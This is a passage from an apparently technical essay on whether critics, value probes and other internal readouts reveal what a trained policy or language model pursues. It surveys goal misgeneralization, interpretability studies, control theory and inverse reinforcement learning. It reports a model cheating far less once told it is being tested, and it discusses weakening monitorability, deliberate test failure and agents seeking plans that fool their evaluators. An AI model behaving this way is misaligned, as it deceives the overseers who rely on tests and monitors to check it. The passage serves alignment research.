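
Li and colleagues turned this test into a score for offline datasets. Let J\* now be the estimated best possible return and J_wrong the lowest true return among policies trained on zero, random and negated rewards. The score is

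$$\frac{J^*}{J^* - J_{\text{wrong}}}$$

If the best possible return is 100 and the worst of the three policies earns 80, the score is 5. If that policy earns 0, the score is 1. An algorithm can do well on a high-scoring dataset without using the reward, so its success there is poor evidence that it maximizes reward well.

The advantage of correct rewards over random ones varies widely across language-model experiments. On MATH-500, correct rewards gave the Qwen model only 7.7 points more than random ones. For the version of OLMo 2 from the end of pretraining, Mao and colleagues measured an average gain of 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. The evidence that the model learned from information in its reward is therefore much stronger for OLMo 2.

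Policies with equal scores may have learned different things. The Qwen model came to use code in nearly all its answers when trained with random rewards. With correct rewards, it used code more at first, then less as its plain-language reasoning improved. The 7.7-point difference may therefore understate how much correct rewards changed the model.

The choice of control also matters, because random rewards remove all information about the answer, while rewarding any answer in the right format shows how much of a gain comes from formatting alone. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both, testing more than one model family, and using test questions written after the models' training data was collected. Random-reward runs vary so much that a single run isn't enough. Developers also have to avoid choosing the best run by its test score, since that reintroduces information about the correct answers.

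If a policy succeeds with the true reward and fails with the control, it needed information from its reward, but this doesn't show that the reward was accurate. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B came within four points of its MATH-500 result with error-free rewards even when rewards were reversed on 40% of its questions. It learned nothing when they were reversed on 50%, at which point the reward no longer favored correct answers overall.

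## From a learned value or reward to a policy's goals: the argument and its premises

Developers mostly judge what a trained system is trying to do by testing how it behaves. This works less well if the system can tell it is being tested. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

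Monitoring AI systems as they work is also becoming harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. It finds that many of the properties that help a monitor catch an AI agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

Developers would therefore like to look inside a system to find out what it is pursuing. A readout is a number or description of what a system values. It can come from an internal component, a separate reward model, or a probe, which is a small network trained to interpret another network's activity. Anthropic already uses other kinds of internal readings in its safety audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which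 an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. For awareness of being tested, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, meaning that the readings linked this awareness to a concrete choice. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior.

### What the argument needs

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy's goal by its behavior. Suppose a policy still acts competently in a new environment but earns little of the reward it trained on. The reward that it now appears to optimize is its behavioral objective, and the failure is called goal misgeneralization. To infer the objective from a recorded run τ, they use Bayes' rule:

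$$P(R \mid \tau) \;\propto\; p(\tau \mid R)\,P(R)$$

P(R) is the prior probability of a candidate reward R, and p(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would produce this run. The method also compares how well goal-directed systems and arbitrary ones explain the run. In a small grid world, it gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that reliably went to the wrong place, and 0.07 to a policy that got stuck when it started somewhere new. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also needs a run in the new situation, and developers would rather know beforehand what the system will do there.

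A readout could provide that knowledge in advance. The argument goes from "this component gives X a high value" to "the policy will pursue X", and it depends on four premises:

1. The readout correctly measures what the component encodes.
2. What the component encodes is a goal, and not something else such as confidence or expected success.
3. The component drives the policy's choices.
4. The connection still holds off-distribution, in situations that training did not cover.

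If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, all four would hold only 41% of the time.

### Does the readout measure what the component encodes?

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, call each number a neuron. They trained a probe to predict from the hidden state whether the model's final answer would be correct, using temporal-difference errors like those that train a critic. Then they removed the inputs that the probe weighted least. The predictions stayed about as good with less than 1% of the neurons left, and the researchers named these value neurons.

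They measured the predictions by the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a problem the model will solve than to one it will get wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. Before the models had written anything, value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, with the number of neurons chosen to give the best result. Question length alone averaged 0.62, and on both benchmarks it predicted the smallest model's success better than the value neurons did. By the end of an answer, this probability was mostly above 0.8 for the probe.

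A probe can reach such scores by detecting anything correlated with success, including signs that a question is easy. In language-model training, PPO's critics were also best at separating easy problems from hard ones. Even if a hidden state contains information about success, the model may not use it.

To test whether the model uses the value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them in one layer to zero and measured accuracy on MATH-500. The table gives averages over four early layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

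| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random 1% | 74.6% |
| Top 1% for a probe that predicts the next token | 76.4% |
| Top 1% by a standard measure of importance | 65.8% |
| Top 1% of value neurons | 20.3% |

The damage was mostly limited to reasoning. In a test on one layer, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 93.0% to 52.8%, while accuracy on two factual recall tests changed by less than four points, rising on one and falling on the other.

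These numbers show that the model's performance depends on something in those neurons, but not that it depends on an estimate of value. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Setting such activations to zero could disrupt later layers whatever they encode. The factual-recall results are only weak evidence against general damage, because long reasoning is more fragile than recall. If damage spoils 5% of steps, it spoils 5% of one-step answers but 64% of 20-step chains.

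A more specific test would raise or lower the supposed value and check whether the model's behavior changes in the predicted direction. Zeroing can't test this, because once the model can no longer reason, its behavior isn't evidence of what it would have preferred.

The same study also found "dopamine neurons," which track sudden changes in the chance of success. When a probe that detects these changes from hidden states chose among four possible next paragraphs, average accuracy on MATH-500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choices. The information is therefore useful, but the researchers' search procedure used it to choose, so the result doesn't show that the models do so by themselves.

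### A goal, or confidence?

Even if the probe measures exactly what Xu and colleagues intended, the probability that the model's answer will be correct, that probability is not a goal. A model that deliberately fails a test may have a hidden state that predicts the failure. The probe would then show a low value even though the model is achieving its goal. Because the researchers trained the probe with correctness as the reward, it finds information about correctness whether or not the model is trying to be correct.

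Expected success also depends on ability. If a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at task A and a 40% chance at task B, its internal estimates may be higher for A even if it is trying to do B.

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) tested a readout of this kind in more detail. It looked for a direction in the hidden states of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, that corresponds to being on the right track. The study used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the player's turns in Qwen's style.

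Suppose the rule is to include a dash. Once the player has discovered this, it writes a new paragraph, and partway through it types the dash. From that point on the paragraph satisfies the rule. The researchers averaged Qwen's hidden states over the text after the dash and subtracted the average over the text before it. They then averaged this difference over all the conversations:

$$v = \text{average over conversations of } \big(\bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}}\big)$$

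The readout for any other text is the cosine similarity between that text's hidden states and v. On 25 new rules, the readout distinguished text after the decisive word from text before that word with a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance.

The readout also followed the model's confidence in other tasks. On competition mathematics, it was higher when the model considered its answer correct, and it dropped just before the model changed course with a word such as "Wait". It tracked actual correctness less reliably. In 225 programming problems, correct code tended to score higher than altered code, but the difference was larger when the researchers had replaced variable names with single letters than when they had added bugs. Renaming variables doesn't stop a program from working, so the axis seems to respond to how orderly the code looks as well as to whether it will succeed.

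Jiang and colleagues then steered the model by adding a multiple of v to its hidden states while it worked. Steering toward high value made the model backtrack less, express more confidence in its answers and write shorter programs with fewer comments. Steering toward low value had the opposite effects. Unlike the zeroing experiment, steering changed behavior in the predicted direction, so the axis does have a causal effect on how firmly the model sticks to its present course.

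To test whether the axis also reflects preferences, the researchers used DPO to train 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five. The trained models picked their word in 88% of trials, up from 27%. But in the readout, the preferred word ranked highest in only 36.2% of trials, up from 21%, which is about chance.

Training raised the readout for the preferred word in 44 of the 50 models, and in ordinary sentences that readout rose about 25 times as much as the readout for other words. An auditor who could compare a model with its earlier version over many trials might well detect the new preference, but the readout from a single trial would usually point to the wrong word.

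Raising a word's value also failed to make the model choose it. When Jiang and colleagues steered the hidden states of an option while the untrained model was reading the list, the model picked that option less often under strong steering in either direction than the roughly 38% of the time it did without steering. They conclude that the axis measures the model's confidence in its own trajectory, not the desirability of the word. The model has no trajectory until it begins to answer, which also fits the finding that DPO raised the preferred word's value in the model's answers but hardly changed it in the user's list.

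A second axis from the same 300 conversations behaved more like a preference. It contrasted whole paragraphs written after the first +1 with the paragraph that had earned it. Steering an option upward along this axis raised its selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%, a small effect that comes from only ten words. Both axes were constructed in reasonable ways, but only the second affected choices from a list, so the result depends heavily on how "value" is extracted.

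An audit could easily go wrong by mistaking a model's confidence for a goal. Among about 57,000 real user prompts, questions such as "is Taiwan China?" had some of the lowest values on the original axis, while requests to extract data from a text had some of the highest. A higher expectation of success on precise requests explains this more simply than a dislike of politics and a liking for data extraction. Another model, which had learned to recognize certain prompts as evaluations, gave those prompts higher values than deployment prompts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this model may associate evaluation with reward, or that evaluations may have clearer criteria for success.

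They also cite Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, who found a direction where steering has similar effects, including on backtracking and stated confidence, and named it a "functional welfare axis". Behavior of this kind evidently fits several labels, so the name researchers give a direction is poor evidence of what it encodes.

### Does the component drive the policy's choices?

A critic avoids part of this problem because its developers know what it was trained to predict. They can read its values directly if they still have it, but they may have discarded it because a PPO policy runs without its critic. Reading those values doesn't establish whether the policy pursues what the critic values, which Langosco and colleagues tested in a video game called CoinRun.

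In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for getting the coin. The researchers trained agents with PPO on a wide variety of levels, always with the coin at the right end next to a wall. They then placed the coin at random. The agents still ran skillfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin, although they missed it somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one.

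To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers compared its values for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also mapped the parts of the image to which the critic's output was most sensitive, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Someone who saw only those maps might have thought that the critic assigned value to both, so even for a critic, the conclusion can depend on the choice of readout.

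Up to this point, the policy's behavior seems to match the critic's values, since the critic gives a high value to the end wall and the agent runs to it. To test whether the policy's goal was what the critic valued, the researchers made the wall permeable. An agent with that goal would have stopped at the wall, or come back to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it ran through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the critic's value was highest just before the wall.

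The policy had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned the intended goal, the coin. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to different inductive biases, meaning that the two tend to pick up different patterns from the same experience. The difference may come from their tasks. A critic has to recognize images that come shortly before a reward, and the wall is an excellent sign that a reward is near. A policy has to choose a button, and in these levels "right" was usually the correct one. Nothing in training distinguished going right from going to the wall, because no level continued past the wall.

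Inspecting the critic would have correctly warned developers that the coin had no influence on its values, but it would also have led them to predict, wrongly, that the agent would stay at the wall. The prediction fails because PPO does not use its critic to choose actions. A planner that chose each move by this critic's values would presumably have stopped at the wall. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch between critic and policy could give a policy the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true values.

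### Does the connection hold in new situations?

In the training levels, an observer could have predicted the agent's route from the critic without error. These predictions would have failed only when the environment changed, which is when developers most need them.

Varying the training levels helps. When just 2% of them had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin far more reliably in the test levels, and a larger share helped further. But it is hard to guess how much variation a task needs. In a maze game, agents trained with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese was instead placed at random within a region around that corner during training, agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

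Later work has reproduced the behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by a different team, repeated the CoinRun experiment and found the same preference for the end of the level. Spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough to make the agent find coins anywhere. The standard agent in *CoinRun* (2023) also followed the wrong goal. In that paper's alternative method, an agent explores 50 test levels without reward, the method forms two hypotheses about the true reward, and a person chooses between them by looking at images. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied similar mazes and confirmed that low-scoring policies were competently reaching the corner rather than failing to navigate. These results all concern the policy's behavior, and the evidence that a policy and its critic can learn different goals still seems to come mainly from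 the original wall experiment.

Even an accurate readout from training can leave the agent's goal undetermined. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time. A readout that described the goal as "the yellow line" would have been correct throughout training but would not have settled which object the agents would choose.

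In the other, agents collected keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of its run trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. During training, an accurate critic would assign a high value to holding a key because keys open chests. It would assign the same value whether the policy pursued keys in order to open chests or as a goal in themselves.

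### Does an aligned agent need a correct evaluator?

If a policy's behavior doesn't have to match its critic's value estimates, perhaps an agent can be aligned without a correct critic. Alignment researchers disagree about this. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner argues that robust grading is "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". Robust grading means scoring plans reliably even when an agent has searched for plans that score highly.

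Turner gives the example of an agent meant to produce diamonds. Its developers could build it to choose the plan that a very intelligent person would expect to produce the most diamonds. But this agent would care about the person's judgment, not about diamonds. A plan that fools the person can score as well as one that works, so the agent has a reason to search for mistakes in the person's judgment. An agent that cares about diamonds has no such reason, because fooling someone produces no diamonds.

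On this view, a critic is a tool for shaping a policy during training, and many of its errors never affect the policy. Suppose a delivery robot's critic would assign a very high value to a forged receipt. If the robot never comes close to forging one in training, no update reflects the error, and the robot has no tendency to forge receipts. The CoinRun result is consistent with this view, since the agent had learned a habit of moving right and was not steering toward what the critic valued most.

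Opponents reply that a critic can also be wrong about situations that do occur. Suppose the critic overrates every parcel with a red label, and such parcels are common in training. Thousands of updates then push the policy toward red labels, and a sufficiently capable robot might later start putting red labels on parcels without needing to consult the critic. How much of the critic's error reaches the policy depends on whether the algorithm uses the critic as the policy's objective or only as a baseline.

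The opponents' case is stronger for model-based agents that carry out whichever plan their critic values most. The critic determines what such an agent pursues, and a longer search is more likely to find a plan that the critic badly overrates.

Turner's side has a good answer to this too. No practical agent can consider every plan, and one that tried would spend effort finding deceptive plans and more effort trying not to be deceived by them. A sensible agent can avoid thinking about ideas that it expects to distort its judgment. The opponents respond that limits on search exist to save time, and there is no reason why they should exclude exactly the overrated plans. If developers knew how to recognize those plans in advance, they would already have solved much of the problem. An agent also needs the right values even without an evaluator. If it acts directly on slightly wrong values, it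 may not try to fool anyone, but it will still use its abilities for the wrong ends.

The experiments with MuZero partly support each position. MuZero plays well although it evaluates unlikely actions poorly, as Turner would expect. But its performance collapsed when the search tried every action, so it could play well with a poor evaluator only because something else restricted the search.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who draws on neuroscience to study AI safety, describes a kind of system whose critic remains important after training. In his account, the brain has a learning subsystem, which builds a world model and generates thoughts and plans, and a largely innate steering subsystem, which supplies rewards. The learning subsystem includes a critic that assigns each thought a value, or valence. The brain keeps high-valence thoughts, which can lead to action, and drops low-valence ones.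 An AI system with this design would constantly consult and update its critic. Its designers would have to ensure that the reward reflects what they want and that the critic's values match the reward where it matters, including for ideas new to the system.

For such a system, reading goals from the critic is much more promising. *Human preferences as RL critic values* argues that a system's values may be much simpler to interpret and even edit in a critic than in the rest of the network, and that human behavior may be governed mainly by something like a critic. One objection is that people often act against what their reward circuits would favor, as when someone avoids an addictive drug for life even though taking it would be highly rewarding. This applies mainly to reading goals from the reward. A critic can already give the thought of taking the drug a low value, based on everything else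 the person knows about it, and reading the critic would then correctly predict that the person will refuse.

The two sides are therefore partly talking about different systems. For a PPO-trained policy that acts alone, the critic is a record of one influence on training. A planner, or a system of the kind Byrnes describes, uses the critic in every decision, so the critic's values are much better evidence of what the system will do. Today's language models don't clearly belong to either group. They have no separate critic when they run, and researchers who look for an internal equivalent have to show that it influences choices as well as confidence. In Qwen3-8B, the value axis influenced how the model continued but not which option it picked.

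### From a wrong readout to a misaligned policy

One might also conclude that a policy is misaligned because the readout looks wrong. This inference relies on the same premises, so anything that breaks the connection between readout and policy undermines it too.

In the word-preference experiment, the trained models picked the right word in 88% of trials, but the axis ranked that word highest in only 36.2%. In at least 52% of trials, then, the model picked the right word although the axis ranked another word highest. An auditor who relied on the axis would have concluded in most trials that the training had failed.

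A policy's behavior can also contradict a readout that has no measurement error. In the offline experiments, the one-legged robot often learned to hop forward well when trained on negated rewards. Anyone inferring its goal from those rewards would have expected it to avoid moving forward.

An alarming value in a critic may not affect what the policy does. Potential-based shaping can give a state a high value without making the policy head for it. PPO made language models better at mathematics even with critics that misjudged individual steps.

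A wrong readout sometimes does accompany a misaligned policy. In CoinRun, the critic ignored the coin, and the agent mostly ignored it too. How much a wrong readout should worry developers depends on how often aligned policies also produce one. Suppose that 10% of policies are misaligned and that 90% of those give a wrong readout. If 60% of aligned policies also give one, a wrong readout raises the probability of misalignment only from 10% to 14%. If just 5% of aligned policies do, it raises the probability to 67%.

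## When success does require a correct estimator, and how to check

Suppose a machine's output y responds to an input u according to

$$y_{\text{next}} = 2y + u$$

but its controller chooses inputs with the model

$$y_{\text{next}} = 4y + 2u$$

To hold the output at 0, the controller solves 4y + 2u = 0 and applies the input u = −2y. The real output, 2y + u, is then 0. The controller succeeds even though both coefficients in its model are twice the true ones, because its choice of input depends only on their ratio. Comparing predictions with results wouldn't reveal the error, since both are 0.

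To bring the output from 0 to 10, the same controller solves 2u = 10 and applies u = 5, but the output reaches only 5. On the next step it solves 20 + 2u = 10 and applies u = −5, which leaves the output at 5.

Any model with the right ratio of coefficients can hold the output at 0, so success at that task doesn't determine the coefficients themselves. In the failed attempt to reach 10, an input of 5 at y = 0 produced an output of 5, so the true coefficient of u must be 1 and, given the ratio, the coefficient of y must be 2.

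### Self-tuning regulators and persistent excitation

A self-tuning regulator is a controller that keeps re-estimating its model from its own operating data and chooses each input as if the latest estimate were correct. In *On Self Tuning Regulators* (1973), Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark analysed one that fits its model by least squares, which gives biased estimates when successive random disturbances are correlated. They showed that if the estimates still converge and the model has enough terms, the regulator eventually controls the output as well as one designed with full knowledge of the system.

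Their regulator can also work when the strength of the input is fixed in advance at a wrong value. The table shows a simplified version for the machine above. The controller fixes the coefficient of u at 2, though its true value is 1, and after each step chooses the coefficient of y that fits the latest observation.

| Step | Estimated coefficient of y (true value 2) | Output y (target 0) |
|---|---|---|
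| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3.875 | 0.03 |

The estimate is exactly right after one step. It then moves away from the true value toward 4 while control improves, because the other coefficient is stuck at 2 and only 4 gives the correct ratio.

More data of this kind won't correct the model. Once the controller applies u = −2y, every pair (y, u) lies on a single line, and the data contain no information about what happens off that line. Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. Write φ for the column of numbers (y, u) at each step. The data are persistently exciting if there are a window length N and a positive number α such that, for every starting time t,

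$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} \varphi_i \varphi_i^{\top} \;\succeq\; \alpha I$$

This means the data vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction within every window. If the model has the right form and the noise is unrelated to the data, least-squares estimates then converge to the true values. Varied steps serve the same purpose in some quasi-Newton methods, letting them recover the true curvature matrix.

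Good control makes this condition harder to meet, because a controller that holds the output still removes the variation that estimation needs. Engineers can add a small test signal to the input, but this makes control slightly worse.

### What broad competence implies about a world model

If a second task can expose a wrong model, an agent that does well at enough different tasks can't have a model that is badly wrong about them. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a version of this for agents that make a single decision after something in their environment changes. A causal model records which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. If an agent makes the best decision after every change in a large class, an observer can use its decisions alone to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its utility (the quantity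 it is supposed to maximize).

Suppose an agent earns 1 for carrying an umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. An observer who doesn't know the chance of rain, p, tells the agent that rain will be forced with probability q and that the weather will otherwise be left alone. The chance of rain is now q + (1 − q)p, and the agent should carry an umbrella once this exceeds 0.5. If the agent switches to carrying one at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2. By mixing other changes in the same way, the observer can infer what causes the weather.

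The observer can still estimate p if the agent is slightly suboptimal. If the agent's decisions can lose up to 0.02 in expected utility, it may switch when the chance of rain is anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51, and the observer's estimate of p is off by at most about 0.016. In general, the estimation error grows in proportion to the agent's loss when that loss is small, although weak causal links may go undetected.

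The theorem assumes that the observer knows the utility function, that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the decision doesn't affect the environment. The last assumption excludes most reinforcement learning, though Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended. The result also fails in a few finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

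*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises two objections. The first is that the agent in the theorem receives a description of each change directly, while a real agent has to discover changes through its senses. Richens and Everitt answer in their paper that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires at least the same knowledge. The second, more serious objection is that the theorem concerns only behavior, so an observer might reconstruct a causal model from an agent that doesn't use anything like it internally.

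Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that act over many steps. The agent receives a goal consisting of up to n subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. The environment has finitely many states, its rules stay the same, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't randomize. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine the probability P of each transition with an error of at most

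$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.075. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the limit rises to 0.22, but it falls to 0.022 if the agent achieves the same fraction on goals with 10,001 subgoals. For a rare event with P = 0.01, and with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 as before, the limit is 0.015. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still be within the limit.

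In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Both require it to try the same action in the same state, say, 100 times. The first goal is achieved if a particular result occurs at most k times, and the second if it occurs more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one goal, and a capable agent picks the more likely one. If the agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 on, the result has a probability of about 0.3.

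These are unusual goals. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, which summarizes a related paper, calculates that an observer with no prior knowledge learns log₂ of the number of actions, in bits, for each state from an agent that maximizes a reward over states. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas specifying the transition probabilities exactly would take infinitely many. Maximizing a single reward therefore requires much less knowledge of the environment than succeeding at every goal in the theorem. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

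In practice, the result may hold more widely than its assumptions suggest. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee placed no limit on the recovered model's error. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Later work relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to randomizing agents that achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only a low average loss. Suppose an agent chooses between pairs of bets, where one bet in each pair wins 75% of the time and the other 25%. If its average loss is 2%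 of the best achievable success rate, it takes the worse bet no more than 3% of the time. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes distinctions that its goals never test.

None of these theorems shows what an agent is trying to do. In the 2025 theorem, the observer chooses the goal, gives it to the agent and sees how the agent acts. Richens and colleagues describe the policy, the goal and the world model as three quantities, any two of which can help determine the third. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, their theorem derives a world model from a policy and its goals, and finding the goal requires the policy and knowledge of the environment. The same accurate world model can serve many different goals, so establishing that an agent has such a model doesn't show which goal it is pursuing.

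### Identifying a reward across environments

Working out a reward from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning, and a single environment is rarely enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed how little one environment reveals, even to an observer who knows the policy exactly. They assume an agent that also earns a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping its choices random, so that it gives every action some probability. Pick any function v of the state. The observed policy π is then optimal, and v is its correct value function, for the reward

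$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big]$$

With ten states and four actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy gives 30 independent probabilities, since those in each state add up to 1, and the other ten numbers needed to determine the reward are the values of the ten states. So an observer who knows only how an agent behaves in one environment learns nothing about what a correct critic for that agent would predict. Cao and colleagues also proved that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant.

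In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, which lies on that path. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent detours to y in a new maze, y must have value. If in another maze it chooses y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, the observer also learns something about their relative values.

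An experimenter who can set the environment's rules freely needs few experiments to find the value an agent places on each state. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in a state or move to its partner. Each experiment halves the candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. The agent then chooses, in each remaining state, between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent gives the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter can test all the states at once, so with 1,000 states, about 27 experiments determine every value to within 0.01.

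Real experimenters have less freedom. In a simulation, Amin and Singh could only rearrange the walls of a 10 × 10 maze in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even in the best result from a single maze, the worst error averaged more than 5.

Environments also have to differ enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) found that conditions which guarantee a transferable reward when the policy is known exactly can fail to do so when demonstrations are limited. The paper's own guarantee requires the environments to differ by a minimum amount, measured by the angles between their transition rules. When teaching uses a single environment, the choice of environment matters too. In an example from *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust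 Reward Learning* (2026), a reward taught in one environment also works in a second, but teaching only in the second doesn't narrow down the possible rewards enough for the first.

The observer can choose the environments as the data come in. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the observer first tries every available environment in turn, then requests demonstrations wherever they would add the most to what it already knows about the reward. In experiments, this method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods.

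All these methods assume that the agent is optimal, or nearly so, in a known way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that without such an assumption, no number of environments is enough to determine the agent's scores. An agent that always picks the option with the highest score behaves exactly like one that has every score's sign reversed and always picks the lowest. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because some wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one. An observer of a trained AI system therefore has to make assumptions about its competence that behavior alone can't justify. Evidence from inside the system could help, but only if it is reliable.

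### Four conditions and their tests

A policy's success is good evidence that its estimator is correct if any seriously wrong estimator would have made the policy fail at something it has done. Developers who want to predict behavior need to infer the policy's behavior from the estimator instead, which is reasonably safe when four conditions hold.

The estimator has to drive choices when the system is deployed, because the theorems don't establish whether an agent uses the model that an observer recovers. Training or testing must have covered the situations that matter, because the controller's error became visible only when its target changed. The readout has to rank options in the same order as the system's choices, because an estimated value can be twice the true one without affecting any decision. Changing the component has to change behavior as predicted, because a readout and a policy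 can agree for unrelated reasons. In CoinRun, the critic and the agent agreed in this way until the wall became permeable.

| Condition | Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimator drives choices | Remove it from the running system, or shuffle its outputs between options | Choices change | Choices stay the same |
| The relevant situations are covered | Run the system where rival explanations predict different choices | It chooses as the readout predicts | It makes a different choice in some situations |
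| The order is right | Rank the available options by the readout and compare with the choices | The top option wins far more often than chance | Agreement is near chance, even if the average level is right |
| Interventions work as predicted | Write down the expected effect, then raise or lower the readout for one option | Choices shift in the expected direction | No shift, the opposite shift or general confusion |

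### Removing the estimator

A policy trained with PPO runs without its critic, so this test needs no experiment. For a planner, developers can switch off the search and measure how well the agent still performs. Hamrick and colleagues' trained MuZero agents needed search in Go and Acrobot but could manage without it on most tasks. On those tasks, the search's value estimates were therefore a weaker guide to the agents' behavior than one would expect from their design.

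Removing the estimator may have no effect because another component compensates for it, or may change the system's choices only because the system no longer functions properly. Shuffling the estimator's outputs is often more informative than setting them to zero, because it keeps the values in their normal range and destroys only the information about which option is better. If shuffling doesn't change the system's choices, the estimator may still have shaped the policy during training. The result shows only that the estimator's current outputs are a poor guide to what the system will do.

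### Testing where explanations disagree

Repeating the same kind of test adds little. A million successful attempts to hold the machine's output at 0 would not distinguish the controller's model from the true one, but a single attempt to reach 10 would. A good way to design tests is therefore to list rival explanations and find situations in which they predict different choices. Villin and colleagues do something similar for learned rewards when they choose environments.

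In a published example of this situation, lava in a maze becomes safe to cross, but the agent can't see the change and has to step on the lava to find out. Balloch compared different exploration methods in these mazes. Some agents found the shortcut across the lava and did better than before the change, but others never found it. Someone who checked only whether those other agents still reached the goal would have concluded that nothing was wrong. To see the problem, they would have had to compare the agents' scores with what the shortcut made possible.

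Passing every test is weak evidence against rare failures. If a system behaves differently from its readout in one situation out of 1,000, 1,000 randomly chosen tests will miss this 37% of the time, and about 3,000 tests are needed to cut that chance to 5%. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble deployment, which they may not if the system can recognize a test. It is also impossible to list every explanation, and a test chosen to distinguish two of them may not reveal a third.

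### Comparing order

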